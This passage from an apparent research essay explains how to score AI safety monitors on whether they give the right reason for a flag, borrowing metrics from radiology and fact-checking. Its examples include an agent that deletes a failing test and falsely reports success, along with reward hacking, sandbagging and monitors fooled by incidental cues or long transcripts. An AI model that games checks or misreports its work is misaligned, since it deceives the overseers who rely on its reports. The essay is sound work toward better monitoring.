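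Having the right answer can also make a judge check the reasoning less carefully. In the null-character case that Li and colleagues reported, all three AI judges had the reference answer and accepted a false analysis. Similarly, a monitor reviewing the checkout transcript might be given a customer complaint that discounts are still wrong. It could correctly conclude that the agent's final report was false and then guess that step 22 was the reason.

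Length makes both problems worse, because each extra step gives a model another chance to suspect the wrong thing. GPT-4.1 rejected 11 percent of sound steps when it judged them one at a time, but it raised a false alarm on 55 percent of complete solutions. In Sun and colleagues' agent sessions, three models cited a right passage an average of 67 percent of the time in the shortest third of transcripts and 42 percent in the longest third, where the median length was about 86,000 tokens (word fragments). The longer sessions may also have been harder in other ways.

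Sun and colleagues found that models usually failed because they misjudged the importance of the relevant passage, not because they overlooked it in a long record. They examined the failures of three models and checked whether the text each model received contained the necessary evidence. It did in every failure on the agent sessions and in 69 to 79 percent of location failures in the test with planted changes.

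Some faults are also hard to trace to a single step. To explain the deleted test, for example, a monitor has to connect steps 27, 31 and 40. Organising the transcript can help. Sun and colleagues wrote a program that groups each request with the actions and replies that belong to it, and gave monitors the grouped version instead of the raw record. All eight models cited a correct passage more often, by about six percentage points on average. In the yes-or-no test on agent sessions, all three models also flagged more of the sessions they should have flagged, with fewer false alarms.

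### Whether newer models do better

The clearest measurements of the gap come from older models. Mittal and Arike tested models from 2025, and the strongest model Wang and colleagues tested was GPT-4o, from 2024. Models have improved greatly since then, so the gap of 26 to 33 points may well be smaller for current models on the same mathematical solutions. But the problem has not necessarily gone away. In the tests on agent transcripts, which used 2026 models, the best model still cited the wrong evidence in 45 percent of sessions.

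Better models generally seem to give better reasons. In *RankJudge*, the strongest judges got the verdict, the turn and the type of flaw all right on most pairs, while the weakest rarely did. But Wang and colleagues found that size alone helped little in their test. The share of wrong locations that were unrelated to the real error fell only from 67 percent in the smallest models, with 1 billion parameters, to 61 percent in one with 70 billion.

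A newer version of a model can also be a worse judge. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked 11th of the 21 judges in *RankJudge*, below the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, and in a smaller comparison it did substantially worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Tang and colleagues tried four new sets of instructions, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, but none raised it to the older model's level. They think the likely reason is that Opus 4.7 controls the length of its own reasoning and often stops too soon. It wrote about 550 tokens per comparison, while the top-ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about 1,700. But writing more did not guarantee a high rank, since several middling judges wrote 7,000 to 10,000 tokens.

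A model's ranking can also depend on whether it wrote the test. GPT-5.5 generated the conversations in *RankJudge* and ranked second as a judge. When Tang and colleagues had Opus 4.7 generate a smaller set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to third, while the order of the other judges barely changed. A company that uses one model both to write synthetic attacks and to monitor for them could overestimate how well that monitor explains its flags.

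## Ways to measure attribution

The benchmarks described so far score attribution by different rules, so 55 percent on one may not be comparable to 65 percent on another. One gives credit only for identifying the exact step, while another gives credit for identifying any one relevant passage. Researchers in radiology and automated fact-checking faced the same problem earlier, and monitor developers can use much of what they learned.

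### Marking the lesion

The standard test of detection in radiology ignores location. The reader rates how likely each image is to show disease anywhere. For every threshold, researchers then calculate what share of the diseased images and what share of the healthy images score above it. Plotting the first share against the second gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect reader and 0.5 for one who guesses.

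*A Brief History of Free-Response Receiver Operating Characteristic Paradigm Data Analysis* credits Bunch and colleagues, in the 1970s, with describing how ROC analysis can go wrong. Suppose a reader misses the cancer in an image but marks healthy tissue instead. These two mistakes cancel out in an ROC analysis, and the image counts as a success. *Counterpoint to Performance Assessment of Diagnostic Systems Under the FROC Paradigm* notes that the patient's cancer then keeps growing, and a doctor takes a biopsy from the wrong place.

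In localization ROC analysis, observers give a location as well as a rating. Starr, Metz and Lusted (1975), in *Visual detection and localization of radiographic images*, studied what happens when observers get credit for a positive response only if they also identify the correct location. Lin and Gifford (2026) used the method in *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task*, where four volunteers rated simulated images and marked where they thought the lesion was.

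That method allows one mark per image. In free-response ROC (FROC) analysis, the reader can make any number of marks, including none, and rates each one. *The FROC paradigm and visual search*, a textbook chapter, defines two quantities:

lesion localization fraction = marks close to a lesion ÷ all lesions

non-lesion localization fraction = marks not close to any lesion ÷ all cases

The free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) curve plots the fraction of targets correctly located against the average number of false marks per image as the rating threshold changes. Both quantities count only marks rated at or above the threshold.

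Monitor A from the earlier example illustrates the difference. It flagged 90 of 100 harmful transcripts, 60 of them for the right reason. Suppose the test also includes 900 harmless transcripts, monitor A flags 60 of those, and each flag cites one step. An ROC analysis would give it a detection rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 6.7 percent. In a free-response analysis, it has located 60 percent of the faults and made 90 false marks in 1,000 transcripts, because the 30 correct flags with wrong reasons count as errors along with the 60 false alarms.

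Someone still has to decide how close to the lesion a mark must be to count as correct. *Spatial Localization Accuracy of Radiologists in Free-Response Studies* describes the usual solution, an "acceptance radius" around the centre of the lesion. For a round lesion 10 millimetres wide, the textbook chapter suggests accepting any mark within 10 millimetres of the centre. It warns against applying this rule rigidly, because what matters is whether the next doctor would find the lesion. For unclear cases, it recommends asking an independent radiologist.

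### The right label with the right evidence

*FEVER* (2018) introduced a dataset for fact-checking claims against Wikipedia. A system labels each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and cites the sentences that justify the label. Under the main measure, the FEVER score, a correct label earns credit only if the cited sentences include all the evidence that human annotators considered necessary.

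A system could meet that requirement by citing everything. To prevent this, the score is based on at most five sentences, as *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (2018) explains. A limit on citations would make sense for monitors too, since a rationale that cites all 40 steps of the checkout transcript includes the right one but saves the reviewer no work.

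The FEVER score gives full credit for the label alone when a claim lacks enough information, because there is no evidence to cite. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), these claims make up a third of the test set, so a system that gave this label every time would score 33.3 percent. The best system in the original FEVER paper scored 31.87 percent. Harmless transcripts raise the same problem, because a monitor that never flags anything handles all of them correctly. Attribution scores for monitors should therefore cover only harmful transcripts, with false alarms reported separately.

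### Matching a step

The simplest attribution score for a transcript compares the step that the monitor cites with the step where the fault occurred. If the monitor cites step c and the fault is at step s, the citation counts as a match when

|c − s| ≤ k,

where k is the tolerance. With k = 0, only step 31 of the checkout transcript counts. With k = 1, steps 30 and 32 count as well. As in radiology, the tolerance should depend on how far a reviewer would look. Someone who opens step 30 will probably see the deletion at step 31, but someone who opens step 22 probably won't.

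A larger tolerance also rewards more lucky guesses. In a transcript of n steps, a random guess matches a fault that isn't near either end with probability

(2k + 1) / n.

For 40 steps and a tolerance of one, this is 3/40, or 7.5 percent. It rises to 27.5 percent with a tolerance of five and 47.5 percent with a tolerance of nine, at which point blaming step 22 would count as correct. Radiologists have the same difficulty. *Using incomplete and imprecise localization data on images to improve estimates* (Swensson, Maitz and colleagues, 1999) presents a method for data in which some locations may be right by chance and others are missing because the reader called the image normal.

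Random guessing can also be too easy a standard to beat, because faults often cluster in certain places. Mittal and Arike altered a step between 30 and 90 percent of the way through each mathematical solution. In a solution of 13 steps, the median length, only steps 4 to 11 were eligible. Someone who always answered "step 7" without reading anything would be within two steps of the fault 62.5 percent of the time. The judges came that close in 76 to 81 percent of their correct flags, which is less impressive than it first appears. Their exact matches are much better evidence of skill, because they named the right step in 63 to 72 percent of correct flags, while a fixed guess would be right only 12.5 percent of the time.

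A simple correction makes results with different chance levels easier to compare:

corrected score = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

A chance-corrected attribution score is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor. The chance level should come from the best strategy that doesn't involve reading the transcript.

Attribution can also be measured by average distance from the fault, but this can rank monitors differently than how often they name the exact step. When DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged an altered solution, it was off by an average of 1.45 steps, the smallest error of the three judges, yet it named the exact step least often. Averaging also requires a rule for missed faults, which have no distance. Mittal and Arike recorded misses as position −1 in one of their averages, which makes missing a late fault count as a larger error than missing an early one.

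### Matching several passages

A rationale may cite several passages, and it may take several to prove the fault. Precision is the share of the cited passages that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant passages that the monitor cites. A measure called F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × relevant passages cited ÷ (passages cited + relevant passages).

Radiologists use the same formula, under the name Dice coefficient, to compare the area a reader outlines with the true area of a lesion. In *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*, an outline counted as correct if the coefficient was at least 0.5.

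Suppose the relevant steps in the checkout transcript are the failed test at step 27, the deletion at step 31 and the false report at step 40. The table scores six possible sets of citations. The last column applies a rule like FEVER's, which requires all three relevant steps within a limit of five citations.

| Steps cited | At least one relevant | Precision | Recall | F1 | All relevant, at most five cited |
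|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27, 31, 40 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 22, 27, 31, 38, 40 | Yes | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 31 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | No |
| 22, 31 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | No |
| All 40 steps | Yes | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.14 | No |
| 22 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Sun and colleagues used the first rule, which is the most lenient, for their agent sessions, so a stricter rule would give lower figures than the 34 to 55 percent reported earlier. The last rule seems too strict here because it rejects a rationale that cites only step 31, the step a reviewer most needs to see.

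The choice of rule also affects how many passages a monitor should cite. The textbook chapter on FROC analysis imagines an observer who has to point out the sun through complete cloud cover. If the observer earns a dollar for a correct mark and loses a dollar for a wrong one, the best strategy is to make no marks. If wrong marks cost nothing, the observer will cover the sky with them. In general, a citation is worth making when its chance of being right is above

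penalty ÷ (reward + penalty).

In the earlier example, checking a step takes two minutes and reading a whole transcript takes 30. If a correct citation saves the reviewer from reading the transcript, an extra citation saves time on average when its chance of being right is above one in 15. This is a reason to keep the penalty for extra citations small, as long as reviewers don't dismiss the flag when the first cited step turns out to be harmless.

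### Matching the kind of fault

A monitor can cite the right step but misdescribe it, for example by reporting that the agent wrote the expected answer into the rounding function at step 31. A location score would give this rationale full credit, but a category score would not, because it compares the reported type of misbehaviour with the true type.

Categories are useful when nobody has labelled the individual steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published MALT, a dataset of transcripts labelled for behaviours such as cheating on a task or giving up too early. Each label applies to a whole transcript, which can have several. METR uses the labels to test detection. They could also be used to check whether a monitor flagged a transcript for the right type of behaviour, but not whether it found the right step.

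Guessing is a bigger problem with categories than with steps. If 70 percent of the harmful transcripts involve tampering with tests, a monitor that always names test tampering will be right 70 percent of the time. Results for each category would show this, as they did for the weak judges that kept naming evasion.

The all-or-nothing score from Tang and colleagues, which requires the right verdict, location and category, makes lucky guesses rare. With 40 steps, a tolerance of one step either way and seven equally common categories, a random guess would get both the location and the category right about 1 percent of the time. But a score of 0 doesn't show which part was wrong, so developers would also need the separate scores.

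### From detection to a joint rate

Once a developer has chosen what counts as a right rationale, three rates summarise a monitor's performance on harmful transcripts:

detection rate (d) = transcripts flagged ÷ all harmful transcripts

attribution given a correct flag (a) = transcripts flagged for the right reason ÷ transcripts flagged

joint rate (j) = transcripts flagged for the right reason ÷ all harmful transcripts = d × a

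Monitor B in the earlier example flagged 80 of the 100 harmful transcripts, all for the right reason.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Attribution given a correct flag | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Joint rate | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Monitor A is ahead by 10 percentage points on detection but behind by 20 on the joint rate. The ranking reverses because a flag with the wrong reason counts the same as a missed case in the joint rate. In the earlier model of confirmed cases, such a flag gets partial credit, depending on how often reviewers confirm flags of this kind.

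None of these rates is enough by itself. A monitor that flagged only the ten most obvious cases, all for the right reason, would have perfect attribution but a joint rate of 0.10. A monitor that flagged 60 cases, all for the right reason, would have the same joint rate as monitor A, but it would need to catch more cases, whereas monitor A needs to give the right reason more often. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* reports separate sensitivities for cancer cases and for locations, and monitor developers could do the same.

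The formula d × a is reliable only if a is measured on the transcripts that the monitor flagged. A separate test in which the model is told that every transcript contains a fault includes cases that the monitor would have missed, so multiplying the attribution rate from that test by d can give the wrong joint rate.

Scoring location can also make it easier to tell two monitors apart. The textbook chapter compares expert radiologists, who find the lesion, with non-experts, who call the same image abnormal because of something else. An ROC analysis can't distinguish between them, so it needs more readers and cases to detect a difference in skill. *Comparison of free-response and ROC analyses in modality comparison studies* (2002) tested this in simulations with five readers and 200 cases, and found more statistical power when the analysis used location. In the example of monitors A and B, the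 difference in detection on 100 transcripts is about 2 standard errors, while the difference in the joint rate is about 3.2. The advantage would disappear if the monitors were equally good at attribution.

### Repairing a step and running the monitor again

The scores above measure whether a rationale is correct. To test whether it is faithful, a researcher has to find out what the verdict depended on, for example by editing the transcript and running the monitor again.

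Suppose a monitor flags the checkout transcript and cites step 22 as the problem. The researcher makes two edited versions of the transcript. The first changes only the cited step, so that the agent leaves the temporary folder alone. The second fixes the real fault by having the agent leave the failing test in place at step 31 and say in its final report that the test still fails.

| Flag after repairing step 22 | Flag after repairing step 31 | Likely explanation |
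|---|---|---|
| Disappears | Remains | The flag depended on the tidying. The rationale is false but faithful, and the flag was correct by luck. |
| Remains | Disappears | The flag depended on the deleted test. The monitor detected the real fault, but its rationale is unfaithful. |
| Disappears | Disappears | The monitor needed both deletions to become suspicious enough. |
| Remains | Remains | Either deletion was enough, or the flag depended on something else, such as a stray line saying "previously flagged". |

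In the last case, the researcher can repair both steps. If the flag still remains, neither deletion was necessary for it.

If the flag disappears only when step 31 is repaired, the monitor can probably detect deleted tests, and the developer should work on the monitor's explanations. If the flag disappears only when step 22 is repaired, the monitor may miss the next agent that deletes a test without tidying up first. Both monitors would get the same detection score on this transcript.

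Mittal and Arike's false-alarm test also works as a repair test, because they ran the judges on each solution both with the altered step and with the original one. GPT-4.1 flagged 89.3 percent of the altered solutions and 54.9 percent of the originals, so restoring the original step must have removed the flag from between 38 and 51 percent of the altered solutions it had flagged. But it had identified the altered step in 65 percent of those solutions. So in at least one in seven of them, GPT-4.1 identified the right step but still flagged the solution after the repair, presumably for another reason. A flag that remains after a repair therefore doesn't prove that the original rationale was unfaithful.

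Models can also give different answers to the same input, so a researcher should run each version several times and compare how often the monitor flags it. If the monitor gives a suspicion score, the change in that score is more informative than whether it flags the case. A third version with an edit to an unrelated step would show how much editing alone affects the result. Li and colleagues used a similar control when they compared suppressing a meaningful internal signal with suppressing random ones.

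The second repair is also difficult because an agent that kept the failing test would probably have acted differently in the remaining steps. The researcher has to rewrite those steps without leaving contradictions that the monitor could flag.

Researchers can also add something to the input and check whether the explanation mentions it. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. They measured how often six models switched to the suggested answer and how often the models mentioned the cue. The same method would work for the "previously flagged" line. If adding the line changes a monitor's verdict but the rationale never mentions it, the rationale has left out something that influenced the verdict.

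To estimate how often a cue influenced a model without being acknowledged, Yang and colleagues multiplied the share of answers that the cue changed by the share of all responses that didn't mention it. That calculation is accurate only if whether the cue changes an answer is unrelated to whether the model mentions it. If a cue changes 20 answers out of 100 and the model mentions it in 50, the product is 10 percent, but the true figure could be from 0 to 20 percent. A test of a monitor should count the cases in which the cue changed the answer and the response didn't mention it.

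### Grading written rationales

It is harder to automatically score a sentence such as "the agent removed a check that it couldn't pass" than a step number, so developers often have another AI model compare the sentence with a reference description of the fault. This grader's task is easier than the monitor's because the grader is given the answer, but it can still be wrong, as the AI judges were about the null characters.

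People should therefore grade a sample of the same rationales, including both right and wrong ones. The sample gives two rates: s, the share of right rationales that the AI grader accepts, and f, the share of wrong ones that it accepts. If the grader accepts a share p of all the rationales, an estimate of the true share of right ones is

(p − f) / (s − f).

Suppose the grader accepts 95 percent of right rationales and 20 percent of wrong ones. It would accept 57 of monitor A's 60 right rationales and 6 of its 30 wrong ones, or 70 percent overall. It would accept 95 percent of monitor B's rationales, all of which are right. The measured gap in attribution would be 25 percentage points, but the true gap is 33. The formula recovers the true values if the grader's error rates are the same for both monitors. The rates might differ if one monitor writes unusually persuasive rationales.

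Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Sun and colleagues averaged the scores of two AI graders, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max, to avoid depending on one family of models. But one of the monitors they tested was GLM-5.3, a newer model from the same family as GLM-5.2. Human grades for a sample of each monitor's rationales would show whether sharing a family with a grader gave GLM-5.3 an advantage.

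### Reviewers' accuracy as a score

All of these scores are stand-ins for whether the rationale helps the reviewer. A direct measure is

value of the rationale = reviewers' accuracy with flag and rationale − reviewers' accuracy with the flag alone.

In the architecture experiment, correct explanations raised accuracy by 4.6 points compared with advice alone, and incorrect ones lowered it by 1.9, though this second figure is uncertain. As a rough estimate, if the same effects applied to flags, monitor A's mix of right and wrong rationales would raise reviewers' accuracy by about 2.4 points, and monitor B's would raise it by 4.6.

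This measure can show whether a rationale helps the reviewer, which a match score does not. A rationale that gives the wrong step number may still lead the reviewer to step 31 if it accurately describes the deleted test, while one that cites step 31 in a paragraph of vague warnings may not help at all.

As in the experiment proposed earlier, reviewers should also have to name the fault, and some of the flagged transcripts should be harmless. Otherwise, a false but persuasive rationale would get a high score just by making reviewers agree. The main disadvantage is that every new version of a monitor would need new human judgements. A developer could use automatic scores for routine testing and occasionally check whether those scores predict how well reviewers do.

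### Planted faults and human labels

Every score needs a reference answer, except the repair tests' measure of what changes a verdict. The easiest way to get a reference answer is to plant a fault in a transcript and record where it is. This requires that the planted fault is a real fault and that the transcript contains no others.

For each planted software change, Sun and colleagues wrote a test that had to pass without the change and fail with it, both when it was the only change and when the other four were present. This showed that each labeled change had its own effect. Tang and colleagues used an AI model to check that the flaw appeared only in the intended turn of a conversation and that the source document supported every other claim. Without such a check, a judge could lose credit for finding a real flaw that nobody had planted.

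Planted misbehaviour may still be easier to find than unprompted misbehaviour. MALT contains 103 transcripts in which agents cheated without being told to, and 1,505 that METR produced mostly by instructing a model to underperform or sabotage its work. METR warns that the instructed examples are often obvious and that strong results on the dataset are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks.

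Human labels can cover real cases, but people make mistakes and disagree. METR presumed 8,229 transcripts harmless without reviewing them by hand, and it estimates that 6 percent of those labels, or about 490, are wrong. A monitor that correctly flagged one of the mislabeled transcripts would be scored as raising a false alarm, so METR reports its monitoring results only on the reviewed transcripts.

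Attribution labels are harder to get right because the annotator has to choose a passage as well as a verdict. In Sun and colleagues' agent sessions, human reviewers kept the evidence an AI model had selected in only 64 of 100 cases. If the researchers had used the model's selections as the reference, they would have scored monitors against different evidence in the other 36. Two reviewers agreed on 92 to 94 percent of the final labels across the three parts of the benchmark, so even an accurate monitor may not be able to reach 100 percent.

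### More than one right answer

A transcript can contain several faults, and one fault can have several adequate pieces of evidence. The FEVER organisers knew that their annotators had missed some sentences that could justify a label. According to *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), they had people review evidence that the competing systems found but the dataset lacked, and used the results to expand the reference answers. Monitor developers could similarly ask people to review citations that don't match the label, and accept any that prove misbehaviour.

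Labels that leave out valid answers can lower a monitor's score. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and recorded a second, independent fault in 34 of them. In eight of those 34, the second fault was in the software running the agents. If the labels listed only one fault per run, a monitor that always named a real fault, but chose at random when there were two, would score 82 percent on average.

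Even for a single chain of events, there can be two reasonable answers to where it went wrong. In 88 of the runs, human annotators had already labelled the decisive step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. Wang and colleagues instead looked for the origin, the earliest step that led to the failure. The two were the same in 40 runs, and the origin was earlier in 37 and later in 11. In the runs where the origin was earlier, an early plan often contained a wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on. When the origin was later, the agents had usually repaired the labelled error, and a different error caused the failure.

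A monitor that named the same origins would score 45 percent against the decisive-step labels, or 59 percent if answers within one step count as correct. Some of the disagreement may be error, because an AI model identified the origins and the researchers have not yet measured how well it agrees with people. Even so, a monitor's score can depend heavily on whether the labels mark the origin or the decisive step.

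In the checkout transcript, which step to label as the fault depends on what the company wants to know. The attempt to fix the bug first went wrong with the unsuccessful change at step 18, but writing code that doesn't work isn't misbehaviour. A company looking for misbehaviour should instead label the deletion at step 31, and tell both the annotators and the monitor that "fault" means misbehaviour.

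Sometimes something other than an agent's action causes the failure. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of 58 runs in one part of the dataset ended when a model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The existing labels attributed the failure to a different agent in 21 of the 25. A monitor that correctly reported the crash in those 21 runs would have lost credit.

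### Faults of omission

Some misbehaviour consists of not doing something, such as skipping a required safety check or stopping work early, so there is no single step to cite. METR's examples include an agent that gave up on a task that other models and people had completed, after using about half of its available tokens.

One solution is to label the period in which the action should have happened. Suppose an agent makes its last change to some code at step 33, never tests it, and submits its work at step 40. Citing any step from 33 to 40 could then count as correct. That window covers 8 of the 40 steps, so a random guess would be right 20 percent of the time.

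Another solution is to label the evidence that makes the omission visible. For the skipped test, this would be the instruction to test all changes and the final report, which doesn't mention testing. A reviewer who reads both still has to confirm that no test was run in between, but knows what to look for.

Sun and colleagues dealt with a related problem by deleting requirements from the instructions for a software project while leaving the finished code unchanged. Monitors had to identify choices in the code that the instructions no longer covered. The researchers could still score location because each missing requirement corresponded to particular lines of code. An action that an agent never took has no such lines, so the written description of what is missing matters more than the step number, and people or a well-checked AI grader have to judge whether that description is right.

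## Whether monitors should be scored on attribution

Researchers who build benchmarks disagree about whether a model should have to give the right reason to earn credit. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang and colleagues describe their yes-or-no scoring as a "deliberate methodological choice". Trustworthy labels for misbehaviour are scarce, and a yes-or-no label leaves annotators less to dispute. They add that this choice doesn't imply that real monitoring is a yes-or-no matter.

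Tang and colleagues took the opposite view in *RankJudge* and gave no credit for a correct verdict if it came with the wrong location or type of flaw. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also object to scoring verdicts alone in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They had 19 models choose the better of two answers and compared the models' reasons with those of human experts. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose correctly about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons matched the experts' only about half as well as o3's did.

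In one example, a user wanted advertising slogans of at most 100 characters, and o3 and o3-mini both picked the right set from two. o3 noticed that the other set broke the limit, while o3-mini praised the winning set for its emoji and for labelling itself "Under 100 Characters". Wang and colleagues call such cases "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, and the example suggests only that o3-mini checked superficially.

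### Lucky flags and incidental cues

Detection scores give monitor A full credit for the 30 flags it explained wrongly, and some of those may have been lucky. But a false alarm rate already shows when a monitor gets lucky by flagging nearly everything, as it did for GPT-5.6 Luna on agent sessions.

Measuring false alarms doesn't reveal when a monitor relies on something that happens to accompany misbehaviour in the test. If every cheating agent in the test also tidies up a temporary folder, and no honest agent does, a monitor that reacts only to the tidying gets a perfect score.

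*hacktrace* (2026), a study of detecting cheating while a model writes code, found a failure of this kind in monitors trained on labels of whether a cheat had succeeded. On problems where the model could edit the tests, these monitors scored 0.88 to 0.99 at picking out successful cheats (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), but only 0.13 to 0.65 at picking out attempts to cheat. Monitors trained on labels of the behaviour itself scored 0.96 or higher on attempts. The gap was much smaller on problems with read-only tests.

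Anyone who tested the first group only on successful cheats would have thought them excellent. But better verdict labels fixed the problem without anyone scoring rationales. The repair test described earlier can also reveal incidental cues, though it requires knowing where the fault is, so it needs almost as much labelling as scoring attribution.

### Whether better reasons carry over to new cases

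If monitors that give better reasons also catch more unfamiliar misbehaviour, attribution would be worth scoring even for a company that never reads those reasons. The evidence that they do is encouraging but indirect.

Training on verdicts alone can transfer badly. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to classify misbehaviour. Training on insecure code cut its miss rate for insecure code from 59 percent to zero, but it then missed 86 percent of cases in which a model had exploited a loophole in a coding task. After training on their full set of 153,581 samples, the model missed 70 percent of unseen loopholes, up from 49 percent before the extra training.

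One possible explanation, from *Critique to Verify* (2025), is that labeling solutions right or wrong doesn't teach a model why a solution is wrong. But Yang and colleagues didn't train a version on reasons, so their result can't show that reasons would have helped.

Wang and colleagues made that comparison with models that judge which of two answers is better. They trained two versions of each of two models on the same human preferences. They rewarded one version only for the right verdict. For the other, they multiplied that reward by a score for the rationale, which was higher when the model gave more of the experts' reasons and listed them earlier. They then tested the models on two separate benchmarks.

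| Model | Benchmark | Rewarded for verdict only (% correct) | Rewarded for verdict and rationale (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |

During training, the two versions earned nearly identical rewards for their verdicts, but their scores on JudgeBench differed by 6 to 9 points. A developer who watched only the verdict rewards would have seen no reason to prefer either version.

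The experts' reasons also contain more information than a verdict alone, so the gain may come from richer training data in general. The model's reasons improved mainly on material like its training data, where the share of expert reasons it recovered rose from 25 to 37 percent. On creative writing, that share rose only from 24 to 25 percent, and training on verdicts alone lowered it to 17 percent.

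In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding a model for accurate reasons improved its reasons but not its verdicts. They trained a model to list the problems in a proof and score it. The model could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaws, so they trained a second model to check whether the reported problems were real, and included its rating in the reward. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the proof scores were no more accurate than before. Because the second model's ratings were used both in the reward and to measure the improvement, some of the increase may reflect learning to produce analyses that the second model rates highly.

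Shao and colleagues measured this on proofs similar to those used in training, while Wang and colleagues used separate benchmarks. That may explain why their results differ, since a shortcut that works on familiar cases does no harm until the cases change.

Longer transcripts are one such change. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found that monitors looking for generally suspicious behaviour stopped distinguishing harmful from harmless transcripts when the transcripts were very long. Having one model extract the relevant facts and another judge them largely restored this ability. But the researchers tailored the extraction to each kind of violation, which a company can't do for violations it hasn't thought of.

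None of these experiments used a new kind of misbehaviour to compare agent monitors that detect equally well but differ in attribution. That comparison would test the argument directly.

### Separate models for flagging and explaining

Correct rationales help investigators find and repair the real fault, and they save reviewers from losing time on cited steps that turn out to be harmless. But the monitor that raises the flag doesn't have to write the rationale. A company could use a cheap monitor to flag transcripts and a stronger model to explain only the flagged ones. In the earlier example with 100,000 transcripts and 1,089 flags, the stronger model would read about 1 percent of the transcripts.

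The company could then score the first model on detection and the second on attribution. It would also have to score the two together, because the reviewer sees only the final result. The second model would need to be able to report that it found nothing, since most of the flags in that example are false. Even strong models often cited the wrong passage in the test on coding agents' sessions.

When a flag automatically stops an agent, the reason for the flag matters little then. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (Ferrao and Kumar, 2026) found that a monitor that writes no rationale could match the best rationale-writing monitor across six benchmarks at a small fraction of the cost. The reason matters later, when someone has to decide whether to restart the agent and what to change before doing so.

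### Vague suspicions and the risk of silence

A monitor may correctly detect that something is wrong without identifying what. Reviewers would still confirm some of these flags, so a scoring rule that discourages such flags could do harm.

To see when that happens, suppose a monitor earns 1 point for a correct flag with the right reason, v points for a correct flag with a wrong reason, and nothing for staying silent. A false alarm costs c points. Let p be the probability that the transcript is harmful, and q the probability that the monitor's reason is right if it is. Flagging earns more than silence, on average, when

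p × [q + (1 − q) × v] > (1 − p) × c.

Take a case in which the monitor has only a vague idea of the fault, so q = 0.25, and let c = 0.1.

| Points for a correct flag with a wrong reason (v) | Flagging pays when p is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0 | 29% |
| −0.5 | Never |

A monitor trained under the first or second rule would flag a transcript with a 20 percent chance of being harmful. Under the third rule it would learn not to flag that transcript, and under the last it would not flag it even if it were certain that the transcript contained misbehaviour. The risk is therefore small if the rule only withholds part of the credit for a wrong reason, but serious if it deducts points.

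Experience with models that review code also suggests caution. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) found that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, and that the right balance between the two wasn't obvious. Harshly penalising invented bugs might therefore lead a model to catch fewer real ones. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which scores models on finding errors in proofs, is more lenient in one common case. Once a proof contains a fatal error, any problems the model reports after that point don't count as false.

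Another solution is to let the monitor flag a transcript without giving a reason, for partial credit. If that earns u points, giving a reason pays only when

q > (u − v) / (1 − v).

The accuracy figures from the architecture experiment suggest that a reason is worth giving when it has more than a 29 percent chance of being right. The harm from incorrect explanations was uncertain there, so the true threshold might be close to zero. It could also be much higher for long transcripts, where a reviewer can lose half an hour to a wrong step number.

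### What the labels cost

Attribution labels take more work than verdicts, and people disagree about them more. For one test, Wang and colleagues had three annotators list the reasons for each of 350 judgements about creative writing, then kept only the 207 examples on which the annotators agreed.

People should agree more easily on misbehaviour than on literary quality, and whoever plants a fault in a transcript already knows where it is. A developer may also be able to leave out the most disputed labels. When Tang and colleagues ranked judges again without requiring them to name the right type of flaw, the order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.968). Type was also a source of disputes, since their manual check of the labels counted a case as ambiguous if the flaw fitted more than one type. They still required judges to identify the right turn, so the result doesn't show that location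 can be left out too.

AI can do part of the labelling. Checking whether a reported problem is real is easier than finding the problem, and Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs. They generated many analyses of each proof and had a model check every problem reported. An analysis counted only if most of the checks confirmed it. If the results were inconclusive, they discarded the proof or sent it to an expert. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and the labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

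However, proofs have a clearer standard of correctness than agents' behaviour does, and AI graders can be misled. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges on answers with ordinary explanations, deliberately persuasive ones, or generic and unrelated ones, and found that a plausible explanation was enough to mislead them. A persuasive rationale could mislead a grader in the same way if the grader doesn't know the planted fault.

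### Rationales trained to convince people

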